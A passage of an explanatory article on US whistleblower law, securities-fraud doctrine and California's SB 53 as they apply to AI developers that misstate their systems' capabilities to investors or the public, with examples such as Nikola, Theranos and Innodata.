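Someone who works for an AI developer and learns that it has deceived investors has two main federal protections. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 also covers people at private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects whistleblowers only if they report to the SEC before the company retaliates. Under Dodd–Frank, a whistleblower can also receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

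Going to a journalist is riskier. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes–Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. Yet journalists exposed almost a quarter of the frauds in the first Dyck study, weighted by size.

An SEC rule bars companies from stopping people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements had broken this rule. The rule doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

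California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at leading AI developers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who notices that the company has inflated a coding score would usually have to rely on other laws. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed broader protection for AI workers.

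### What this system misses

Exposure usually comes late. Nearly four years passed between the Nikola One's unveiling and Hindenburg's report, and Theranos had been selling tests for two years before Carreyrou's first article. Courts are even slower. A buyer who has to choose an AI system this month can't wait for a verdict, but it helps to ask for specific claims in writing, because the threat of a verdict may make the seller answer more carefully.

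Short sellers can move faster, but only against companies with traded shares, and they profit from a fall whether or not their accusations are fair. In February 2024 the short-selling firm Wolfpack Research accused Innodata, a listed data company, of exaggerating its AI, and the shares fell by about 30 percent. Innodata's revenue then almost doubled that year. The accusation could still be true, because much of Innodata's business was preparing training data for AI developers, which takes a lot of human work. But investors who took the report to mean that the business was failing made a costly mistake. A short seller's report is most useful when it gives evidence that others can check, such as the location of a road.

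The law is also better at punishing false statements than misleading impressions. Securities law forbids half-truths, statements that mislead by leaving out something important. But in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone. A company that posts an impressive video with a vague caption is therefore harder to pursue than one that falsely writes "no human input". Nikola's defence of the words "In Motion" relied on this difference. The jury heard about many other false statements, so its verdict doesn't show whether the video and its title would have been enough to convict.

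Understating a capability can also break the law, but few people have a reason to sue over it. In April 1964 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur played down rumours of a large ore discovery in Canada, then announced a major find four days later. Investors who sold their shares in between sued and won. They could do so because the truth came out quickly and they could calculate their losses.

If an AI developer played down a dangerous ability, the people at risk might never have owned its shares. SB 53 lets the state seek fines from a large developer for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover ordinary abilities. A company that understated how many office jobs its model could do, for example to avoid regulation, would mislead workers and governments, but its shareholders might well benefit.
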